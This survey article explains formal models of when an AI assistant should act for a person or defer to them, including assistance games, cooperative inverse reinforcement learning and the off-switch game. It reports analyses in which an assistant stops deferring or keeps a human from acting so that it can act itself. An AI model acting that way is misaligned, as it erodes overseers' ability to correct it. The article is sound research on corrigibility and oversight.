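# Formal models of when an assistant should act for a human or preserve the human's choice

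## The decision to help, take over or step back

Formal models of assistance describe mathematically how an AI system should help a person whose wishes it knows only in part. An assistant that can do a task better than the person it serves might do the task, propose a way of doing it and wait for approval, or leave it alone. Researchers in robotics and AI have built two main families of model for this choice. In one, the assistant works out what the person wants and helps them get it. In the other, it protects or enlarges the range of things the person can bring about, whatever they turn out to want. The two approaches often lead to the same act, but they tend to lead to different ones when someone tries to hand over a whole class of decisions.

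Suppose a person with some savings and a vague plan to buy a flat tells an assistant, "from now on handle my finances, and do not ask me." For three months the assistant only pays the bills. In the fourth, it finds that the savings would earn noticeably more in an account that locks them up for five years. It could move the money, suggest the move despite the instruction, or leave the savings where they are.

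This finances case is no longer very hypothetical. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting people connect their bank, card and investment accounts to ChatGPT for budgeting advice, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026). The Next Web reported that ChatGPT can see balances and transactions but cannot change anything in the accounts, so the feature stops well short of a handover. By November, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), AI could pay bills, move money and make financial decisions on a person's behalf.

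The person's sentence is a handover request, meaning a statement that asks the assistant to take over a class of decisions. It runs together four things:

- The words. Taken literally, "handle my finances" covers the five-year account, and "do not ask me" rules out checking first.
- The goal behind the words. The person may want the best return on their money, or may only want to stop thinking about due dates.
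- The options the person keeps. Locked savings cannot become a deposit on a flat next year. It also matters whether the request is revocable, that is, whether the person can take the decisions back.
- The person's ability to do the job later. Someone who has not read a bank statement in six years may have every right to take the job back and no idea how to do it.

These can conflict. Moving the savings would follow the literal request, and perhaps serve the goal, but it would close off options. Insisting on a monthly budgeting lesson would protect the person's ability to budget but ignore the request. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people sometimes prefer a machine to follow the intent behind a request over its literal content.

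Each formal model centres on one or two of four things: the person's goal, what they say, their options and their later ability. Assistance games are about the goal. In these games, the human and the assistant share a reward function that only the human knows, and the assistant treats what the human says as evidence of it. Models of obedience are about how far an assistant with its own estimate of the goal should be bound by what the person says. Empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can change, is about options. A smaller body of work covers how help affects later ability. Anything a model leaves out affects the assistant's choice only if a designer adds it by hand.

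### The tools the models share

Nearly all of this work starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the standard definition, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out, an MDP has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function giving a number for each action in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

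$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

For example, suppose the state is "500 dollars in the account, 450 dollars of rent due tomorrow". The action "pay" leaves 50 dollars and no debt, with reward 0, while "wait" leads to a late fee, with reward −40. A policy of paying any bill due within a day picks the better action.

In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything that matters later. If the state lists balances and bills but not the person's skill with money, the model includes no penalty for losing that skill, however much the loss would harm the person.

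An assistant also has to act on facts it cannot see, above all what the person wants. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this with an agent whose observations are only statistically related to the true state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. After each action and observation, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each state by how likely the observation is in that state, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four cells. The robot can recognise only the third cell, the goal, and starts out equally unsure among the other three. It moves east, knowing that one move in ten goes the wrong way, and does not see the goal. Its belief becomes 10% for the first cell and 45% each for the second and fourth.

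In a POMDP, gathering information is an action like any other. Asking a question delays the assistant, but the answer gives it information. "Do not ask me" can therefore be read fairly naturally as adding a large penalty for asking, or removing that action, so that the assistant has to learn from whatever else the person does.

To learn from what people do, the assistant needs a model of how wishes turn into behaviour. The usual choice is the noisily rational human ("Boltzmann-rational" in the technical literature), who mostly picks the better option and errs more often when the options are close in value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person with reward function $r$ picks option $c$ from a set $C$ as

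$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward of what the option leads to. The number $\beta$ stands for how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit they always choose the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better one 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3.

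Jeon and colleagues derive this formula from the weak assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. If nothing else is known about the person, the formula gives the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the one that requires the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower $\beta$.

They also apply the formula to behaviour that does not look like a choice. They treat switching a robot off as a choice between letting it continue and stopping it, and a spoken instruction as a choice among the things the speaker could have said. They point out that the assistant can get these alternatives wrong, because nobody observes them. In the finances case, if the person was choosing only between "do not ask me" and "ask me about everything", the request is weak evidence about what they want for large, rare decisions. It is much stronger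 evidence if they also considered "ask me only about the big ones" and rejected it.

The assistant can combine the formula with Bayes' rule to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Suppose it thinks the person is equally likely to be saving for the long term, which makes a locked account better than an open one by 2, or to want cash at hand, which makes it worse by 2. If the assistant then sees the person move money into a locked account, the probability of the long-term goal rises from 50% to 88% with $\beta = 1$, and to 99.8% with $\beta = 3$.

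An assistant that overestimates $\beta$ can become too sure of what the person wants. If the true $\beta$ is 1, someone who wants cash at hand would still make this transfer 12% of the time, but an assistant that assumes $\beta = 3$ would almost rule out that preference after a single observation. Ghosal and colleagues (2022) found more generally, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, that overestimating $\beta$ is particularly harmful to inference about rewards and that estimating it from data avoids much of the harm.

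The noisily rational human is also the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training language models on people's comparisons between outputs. Horter and colleagues object that practitioners typically fix one $\beta$ for everybody, as if all errors were random noise, when many are systematic. For instance, people overweight immediate rewards and anchor on the first number they hear. They propose having a language model estimate how likely each judgment is to reflect a bias, then lowering $\beta$ for the suspect ones. In their tests, models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often. Ghosal and colleagues are less critical of the basic model, because they found that a learned $\beta$ approximates many known biases well enough to improve inference. In both approaches, lowering $\beta$ toward zero makes the assistant discount a biased choice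 but never leads it to conclude that the person wanted the opposite, which is sometimes the case.

The remaining tool belongs mainly to the models that protect options. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits, and for equally likely outcomes it is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pin one down. The mutual information between a person's action $A$ and the resulting state $S$ is

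$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

or the uncertainty about the result that goes away once one knows the action. Take a dial with eight settings, each producing a different room temperature. If the person turns it at will, using all settings equally often, the eight distinguishable outcomes are 3 bits: three questions without knowledge of the setting, none with it. Disconnect the dial and let the temperature wander among the same eight values, and the mutual information is 0 bits. The room varies as much as before, but the person has no part in it.

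### From Wiener's warning to two kinds of model

The worry behind these models is much older than the models themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, considered machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in. He wrote that anyone using such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

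Wiener also argued that being able to stop a machine is not enough if a person lacks the information to know when to stop it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles may work well but send back no sense of the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, in the finances case, someone who has told an assistant not to ask can still cut off its access to the accounts, but may never find out that they should.

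Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, turned the first half of the warning, about purposes, into a computational problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that scores well on it. Russell posed the inverse problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour, what it senses and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for finding one.

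Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A person who never touches their savings may be planning to buy a flat, afraid of losing their job, or unable to remember the password. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir therefore kept a probability for every candidate reward function instead of choosing one. They treated each action as evidence, and modelled how likely it was under each reward function with the same exponential form used for the noisily rational human.

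*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) goes beyond inferring a person's reward function to choosing actions that help them. In its hidden-goal MDP, a person picks a goal that the assistant cannot see, and the two take turns acting. The assistant updates its belief about the goal after each of the person's actions and can always choose a "noop", which does nothing. In one test, people moved through a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold, opening a door at every step, while the assistant tried to open the right door ahead of them. The assistant cut the number of actions they needed by just over half. Opening doors at random would have cut it by 25%, and knowing the goal in advance would have cut it by 78%.

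The assistant in that test never chose to do nothing, because opening a wrong door carried no greater penalty than the noop. Where wrong help is penalized more, Fern and colleagues note that their method often selects the noop while the goal is still very unclear. This assistant steps back when it is unsure of the goal, and it ignores the person's wish to do the task themselves unless someone includes that wish in the rewards. The version of the model with the strongest guarantees also assumes that the person is competent without help, always notices and uses help that serves their goal, and is no worse off when the help offered is useless. These assumptions are reasonable for opening doors but rather generous for decisions about savings.

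Fern and colleagues also treat the human as part of the environment, with a fixed policy that responds to the situation and the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies this as the key difference from its own model, the assistance game, in which the human is a player with a reason to teach. The paper also makes two criticisms of plain inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts their reward function will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as they would alone, but quietly making a cup of coffee is a poor way to show a robot where the spare beans are. A handover request makes little sense coming from a fixed policy, because a person makes the request expecting the assistant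 to interpret it and act differently afterwards.

After 2016, some researchers kept refining goal inference, and Jeon and colleagues extended it to nearly any kind of human behaviour. Others doubted that inference was a safe foundation. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) points out that it can fail when people are not noisily rational or when the assistant's list of candidate goals omits the true one. The paper proposes that the assistant instead increase the person's control over their surroundings, without guessing the goal.

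Du and colleagues also raise a problem that remains even when the assistant has correctly identified the person's goal. In their example, a person is trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could move the objects so that the person can walk through, or it could carry the person to the far end. They say that either may be appropriate, depending on the context, and that the boundary between assisting people with a task and solving it for them is "not clearly defined".

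An example with made-up numbers shows why "taking over" needs a definition. Suppose a robot can carry a person to the far end of a path in one minute, or clear the path so that they can walk there, which takes three minutes in total. If the reward function counts only the minutes until the person arrives, the robot carries them, and nothing in the reward identifies this as taking over. Another measure is the number of places where the person could choose to end up. Clearing the path lets them stop at any of eight distinguishable spots, which is 3 bits, while a robot that carries them to the end regardless leaves them 0 bits. By this measure, the robot should clear the path. But a robot that carries the person and obeys "stop" and "go back" gives them the same eight spots, and so the same 3 bits, in less time. The measure then no longer favours clearing, although the person walks only if the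 path is cleared. That difference may matter a great deal to somebody recovering from a leg injury, while somebody who cannot walk has no use for the cleared path.

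## Assistance games and a goal only the human knows

Whether somebody would rather walk down a path or have a robot carry them is a fact about what they want, and an assistance game treats such facts as things only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. It has two players, the human $H$ and the assistant $R$ (for "robot"), and the following parts:

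- $S$, the states of the world.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and to the assistant.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the transition function, which here depends on both players' actions.
- $\Theta$, the possible values of a parameter $\theta$ that encodes what the human wants. The true $\theta$ never changes during the game.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward function. Both players score the same number.
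- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the probability of each starting state and each $\theta$ before play begins. Both players know this prior.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor.

The game begins with a random starting state and a random $\theta$, and only the human sees $\theta$. At every step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The assistant's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on $\theta$. An optimal solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

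When players share a score but hold private information, general algorithms for finding their best pair of policies take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because $\theta$ is the only private information. It can be recast as a problem for an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players can see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule with an action for each possible $\theta$, such as "if you want cash at hand, do this; if you want long-term growth, do that". The human then takes the action listed for their own $\theta$. The coordinator never observes $\theta$ directly, so it faces a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this POMDP has only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ states, and that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a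 policy that earns the same reward.

In a POMDP, the belief about the hidden state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. Only $\theta$ is hidden here, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about $\theta$. In this model, an instruction such as "do not ask me" matters only as evidence, so the assistant can forget it after using it to update that belief.

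### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a human who needs office supplies. The human makes two items: two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The assistant watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. With $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples, both players score

$$\theta p + (1-\theta) q$$

where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely at the start.

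On its turn, the assistant values each option using $\hat\theta$, the average of the values of $\theta$ it still considers possible. To the assistant, 90 paperclips are worth $90\hat\theta$, 90 staples are worth $90(1-\hat\theta)$, and the mixed batch is worth 50 regardless of $\hat\theta$. So it makes the mixed batch when $\hat\theta$ is between 4/9 and 5/9.

A human acting alone would get $2\theta$ from two paperclips, $2(1-\theta)$ from two staples and 1 from one of each. They would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 1/2, when all three options would be worth the same.

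With the assistant watching, two staples lead it to make 90 more, for a total of $92(1-\theta)$. Two paperclips lead to a total of $92\theta$. One of each leads to the mixed batch and a total of 51. The human should therefore make one of each when

$$51 \ge 92(1-\theta) \quad \text{and} \quad 51 \ge 92\theta$$

which means when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554.

The assistant's policy is also a best response to the human's, so neither player can do better by changing policy alone. The average $\theta$ is 1/2 among humans who follow the rule and make one of each, so the assistant should make the mixed batch. The average is about 0.22 among those who make two staples, so the assistant should make 90 staples.

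A human with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples. Making one of each item instead of two staples loses them 0.02 on their own turn, but the assistant then makes a mixed batch worth 50 instead of 90 staples worth 45.9. This example proves that acting as an expert would act alone is not always the best way to teach an assistant, even one that expects expert behaviour. On average, the expected total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because only about 11% of humans have a $\theta$ in the range where teaching changes what they do.

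Although the reward function has no term for teaching, the human teaches because the assistant's later actions count toward the human's score, and the assistant learns for the same reason. The same incentive can lead the assistant to ask questions. If it had to produce its batch without seeing the human make anything, it would make 50 of each and score 50. If it could first ask for $\theta$ and get a truthful answer, it would average about 67.8, so it should ask whenever asking lowers the score by less than 17.8.

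Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger simulation, where a simulated human steered a robot around a grid and the robot then collected reward by itself from a random starting point. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teaching demonstrator visited both good areas. Robots did better after the teaching demonstrations, across 500 randomly drawn reward functions per condition.

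### When the assistant takes over

On its turn in the paperclips game, the assistant acts alone and gets no further evidence about $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a deployment phase, and they prove that the assistant's best policy in it is to act as though the average $\theta$ in its belief were the true one. The assistant takes over completely even if it is very unsure what the human wants, because it would learn nothing by waiting.

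Waiting makes sense when the assistant expects more evidence. In the example of the five-year savings account, suppose the assistant thinks it 60% likely that the person wants long-term growth, which makes locking the money worth 2, and 40% likely that they want cash on hand, which makes it worth −2. Locking the money has an expected value of 0.4, so the assistant does it if no more evidence is coming. Now suppose that the assistant will know by next month which the person wants, and that a month's delay reduces the value by 0.1. Waiting is then worth $0.6 \times 2 - 0.1 = 1.1$, so the assistant waits.

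The instruction "Do not ask me" makes the finances case more like a deployment phase, but probably not fully one, because the assistant can still see what the person spends. It would learn a lot about the flat from a payment to a surveyor.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses a version of the game in which the human can either reveal their whole reward function in a single turn or do nothing. Until the human reveals it, the optimal assistant balances expected reward against its ability to serve the range of goals the human might have. Afterwards it can optimise the goal it has learned. The assistant keeps open its own options for serving the human. In this version, the human can affect the world only by communicating, so the assistant has no task to leave to them.

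In both models, uncertainty gives the assistant only a temporary reason to hold back, so any lasting reason has to come from the reward function.

### Rewards that depend on who acts

The reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ depends on both players' actions, so the reward can be higher when the human pays the rent than when the assistant does, even though the landlord gets the same money. This is easy to overlook because the usual examples score only the result. In the office-supplies game, for example, a paperclip is worth the same whoever made it.

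Suppose a bill paid on time is worth 1, the assistant never misses one, and the human forgets one in ten. The human also values paying a bill themselves at an extra $w$. Leaving the bill to them is worth $0.9(1+w)$ on average, compared with 1 if the assistant pays it. The assistant should therefore leave it to them if $w$ is more than 1/9, even though it is more reliable at paying bills.

But this works only if the designer included such values of $w$ in $\Theta$. If every reward function in $\Theta$ has $w = 0$, the assistant can never learn that the human likes paying their own bills, whatever the human does. When the human keeps taking bills back, the assistant must attribute this to something else, perhaps error or a wish to pay late. A reward defined on states alone has the same limitation, unless the state records who did what.

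### A goal the human may not know

The definition also assumes that the human knows $\theta$ from the start, which is a strong assumption if, for example, the human has only a vague plan to buy a flat. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) dropped this assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In their model, the human repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like someone in front of a row of slot machines, and learns what each is worth by trying it. The assistant sees the choices but not the payoffs.

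They found that a human who does better alone is not necessarily easier to help. How well the assistant can help depends on how much the human's choices reveal about the payoffs. For instance, someone who repeats an option after every good result and switches after every bad one reveals each result, though this may be a crude way to choose.

In a retrospective, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, Chan gives the example of foods such as durian and cilantro, which people often cannot judge without tasting. When people don't yet know what they like, the assistant's problem is much harder because the assistant needs a belief about what the human believes about their own reward. In a second part, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan worries that the setting may be too simple to be interesting, but stands by the lesson that if people are still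 learning what they want, the assistant has to model that learning and not treat an early choice as a settled preference. If people would learn what they want by doing a task, taking it over may also prevent that learning.

Another problem is that the designer has to list the possible goals in advance. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list with an unbounded set of goals that can change during the interaction. Its method, GOOD, extracts candidate goals in ordinary language from a conversation. It then has a language model simulate users with different intentions and uses the responses to estimate each goal's probability. The set could in principle come to include a wish the designer hadn't thought of, such as "I want to learn to do this myself."

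### Solving larger games

The coordinator in the POMDP reduction has to choose among all $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ possible rules for the human. With three human actions and ten possible goals, that is 59,049 rules at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm plans with the assistant's response to each human action specified, so it can compute the human's best action for each $\theta$ directly. They prove that the solution is still optimal. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard exact method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while theirs solved the game with six in about 0.3 seconds. Their method also allows for noisily rational humans, whereas the original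 reduction needed a perfectly rational one.

These were still tiny problems, and assistance games did not catch on as a way to train AI systems. According to Chan, this was because they were too hard to apply to large models, and because reinforcement learning from human feedback, a cruder method, had become the default by 2022.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, made the largest increase in scale so far. In their game, a human builds a house in Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. With an 11 by 10 by 10 block space and ten block types (counting air), there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores 1 and each incorrect one scores −1, whether the human or the assistant makes it.

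Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and got an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training most of its blocks are wrong, so it learns to stop building before it learns to work out what the human is making. This might look like respect for the human's wish to build. They then tried scoring the assistant only on its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because such an assistant may have an incentive to keep the human from acting so that it can act instead.

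AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, then uses those predictions to compare the assistant's possible moves. A simulated human working alone completed 71% of the house on average and needed 200 block actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80% of the house. The human needed 158 block actions, and the assistant built about 27% of the house.

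The assistant's performance depended heavily on which simulated human it was trained with. Simulated humans that chose approximately optimal actions, including a noisily rational one, built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Assistants trained with these models did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players, using 18 recorded sessions from five people. This is fairly direct evidence against relying on a noisily rational model of the human in a task like this one.

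Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 participants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with an actual expert. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them.

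Laidlaw and colleagues' study shows that assistance games can work at a reasonable scale, at least where the goal is a fixed blueprint and each step is easy to score. It is less informative about when an assistant should step back, because one that built the whole house while the participant watched would have scored just as well. They also sketch a way to train language models with this approach, in which a second model would judge whether the task is complete at the end of a conversation. That judgment would also leave out who did the work.

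### Agreeing on what a signal means

AssistanceZero learns the best response to a fixed model of the human, so it again treats the human as part of the environment. In the full game the human adapts too, and the optimal pair of policies requires the two players to coordinate perfectly before the human learns $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is clearly infeasible in reality. Coordination also depends on the shared prior, because a human who does not know what the assistant believes cannot easily work out what would change those beliefs.

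The resulting signals can be strange. In the cooking game, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. In the optimal solution, they prepare tomatoes if they want soup and do nothing for a turn if they want a sandwich. Waiting wastes the turn, but preparing bread or meat wouldn't show which dish they want, because either would fit both recipes. A real cook, however, may pause just to think. In simulations with four recipes, Malik and colleagues found that the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human signalled in this way, even if the human was noisy. When the human cooked as if alone, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time with a rational human and 40% with a noisy one. A pilot study suggested that real people do teach to some extent, although Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

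*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the human and the assistant can learn to coordinate over $T$ rounds with no shared prior. The human's preference may differ in every round. The human sees it and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both then see the reward. An assistant's policy works like a menu, since each human action triggers one response and the human picks the best entry. Each new entry adds less when the menu already holds more. This property, called submodularity, allows efficient algorithms to guarantee a fraction $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction, under a standard assumption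 in complexity theory.

Their bound on the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the bound on the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new policy through a sequence of actions, the bound on the total grows as $T^{1/2}$, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

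The assistant's task is simply to keep a separate record, for each human action, of which responses have worked lately. The human must compute good joint policies and rarely switch between them, which is a lot to ask of a person. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, but someone who has said "do not ask me" may never supply one. Preferences can change, but their whole sequence is fixed before play begins, so the guarantee does not cover an assistant whose help changes what the person wants.

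Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for games in which the right signal is obvious enough that no long learning process is needed. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each, the human first. A squat shape needs both blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot starts out 20% confident in the squat shape, and the human places a block at the side. A literal robot, which assumes that the human acts as if alone, reasons that this move is certain if they want the squat shape and has a 50% chance if they want the tall one. Its confidence in the squat shape becomes

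$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.33$$

so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human had started on top, the robot would have added a block at the side, with the same result. Whenever its initial confidence in the squat shape is below 1/3, no move by the human can get that shape built.

A pragmatic robot assumes that the human chooses a move partly to inform it. A human who wanted the tall shape would have started with a block on top, because that rules out the squat shape, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the human wants the squat one. In the limit of a fully rational human, the robot becomes certain after one move, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the human's reward.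 Checking the condition and computing the solution takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The paperclips game meets neither part of the condition, because three actions cannot distinguish every value of $\theta$ and the human with $\theta = 0.49$ loses 0.02 in reward by signalling.

Lazarski and Fisac argue that pragmatic robots give people more control even if the model of the human is somewhat wrong, because they respond more strongly to what people do. That seems right about control, but it can lower the average success rate. Suppose 20% of people want the squat shape, and nobody knows the convention, so those who want the tall shape start at the side half the time. The literal robot builds the right shape for 80% of people, and the pragmatic robot for only 60%. If everyone knows the convention, the pragmatic robot always succeeds, while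 the literal one still builds the wrong shape for everyone who wants the squat one.

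## When a helper should leave the final decision to the human

A robot that is unsure which shape somebody wants could also show them its next move and let them stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this option in a very small assistance game. The assistant has one action in mind, which is worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant moves first and has three choices:

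- Act, which gives the human $U$.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for $U$, or switches the assistant off, for 0.
- Switch itself off, for 0.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game fits any situation where an agent can leave a decision to a human. In the finances case, acting means moving the savings into the five-year account, and "off" means leaving them where they are.

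Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human approves an action worth $U$. The assistant's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the human is rational, that is, if they approve the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0. If the action is good, waiting gives the human $U$, the same as acting and more than switching off. If the action is bad, waiting gives them 0, the same as switching off and more than acting. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative for every value of $U$, and so also on average. It is strictly better if the assistant thinks both cases are possible.

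They compare this to the standard result that someone who maximises expected utility cannot expect to lose by learning something for free before a decision, because they can still make the choice they would have made without it. Here, the assistant learns from the human's answer whether $U$ is positive.

For example, suppose the assistant thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average. If the assistant waits, a rational human approves the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so waiting yields 7 on average.

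All of this requires the human's decision to track $U$. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield only 0.5.

### A human who makes mistakes

People sometimes approve bad plans and reject good ones. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

$$0.7 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.3 \times 20 \times e = 7 - 13e$$

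which beats acting as long as $e$ is below 6/13, or about 0.46. More generally, let $G$ be the possible gain times its probability and $L$ the possible loss times its probability. Waiting avoids a share $1-e$ of $L$ and gives up a share $e$ of $G$, so it beats acting when

$$e < \frac{L}{G+L}$$

With the same stakes of +10 and −20, the tolerable error rate falls quickly as the assistant becomes more confident:

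| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, no errors | Highest error rate at which waiting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

So an assistant that is 99% confident should act without asking a person who is wrong one time in thirty, even though that person is reliable by ordinary standards.

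One way deference fades is that the assistant learns what the human wants and so loses its reason to hold back, as happens in larger assistance games. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* treats this as an objection to relying on uncertainty at all to keep an assistant deferential. But the learning may take a long time. Lazarski and Fisac prove that when a choice is optimal under two goals, an assistant that takes choices literally can see it and still be unsure which goal the person has, however rational the person is.

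A helper also has less reason to defer when the human seems less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They argue that the car should not give the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong with its driving. They add that this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because what matters is the ability to judge the decision.

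They also work out the case of a noisily rational human. If the assistant's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrides the assistant's best guess and $\pi'$ is the rate at which approval becomes more likely as $U$ rises. The second term is what overrides would cost if they came at random. The first is what the assistant gains because they don't. Take $\mu = 1$ and a human with $\beta = 1$. With a standard deviation of 2, $\Delta$ is about 0.2 and the assistant waits. With a standard deviation of 0.5, $\Delta$ is about −0.2 and it acts.

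An assistant made as unsure as possible about what the human wants cannot pick a sensible action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that adding uncertainty beyond what the evidence justifies lowers the value the assistant provides, and that the loss is steeper when the assistant has more actions to choose from.

Wängberg and colleagues drop the assumption of a normal distribution and let the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions. The best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's reliability in each case. This model can describe people who approve everything without reading it. They never reject a good action or stop a bad one, so in the 70% example, waiting for their decision yields 7 − 6 = 1, the same as acting without asking.

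Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational human as someone trying to minimise their own utility. This is an odd picture of human error, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because anyone who errs between two options picks the worse one. Their more substantial objection is that the assistant in that model never learns anything about what the human prefers.

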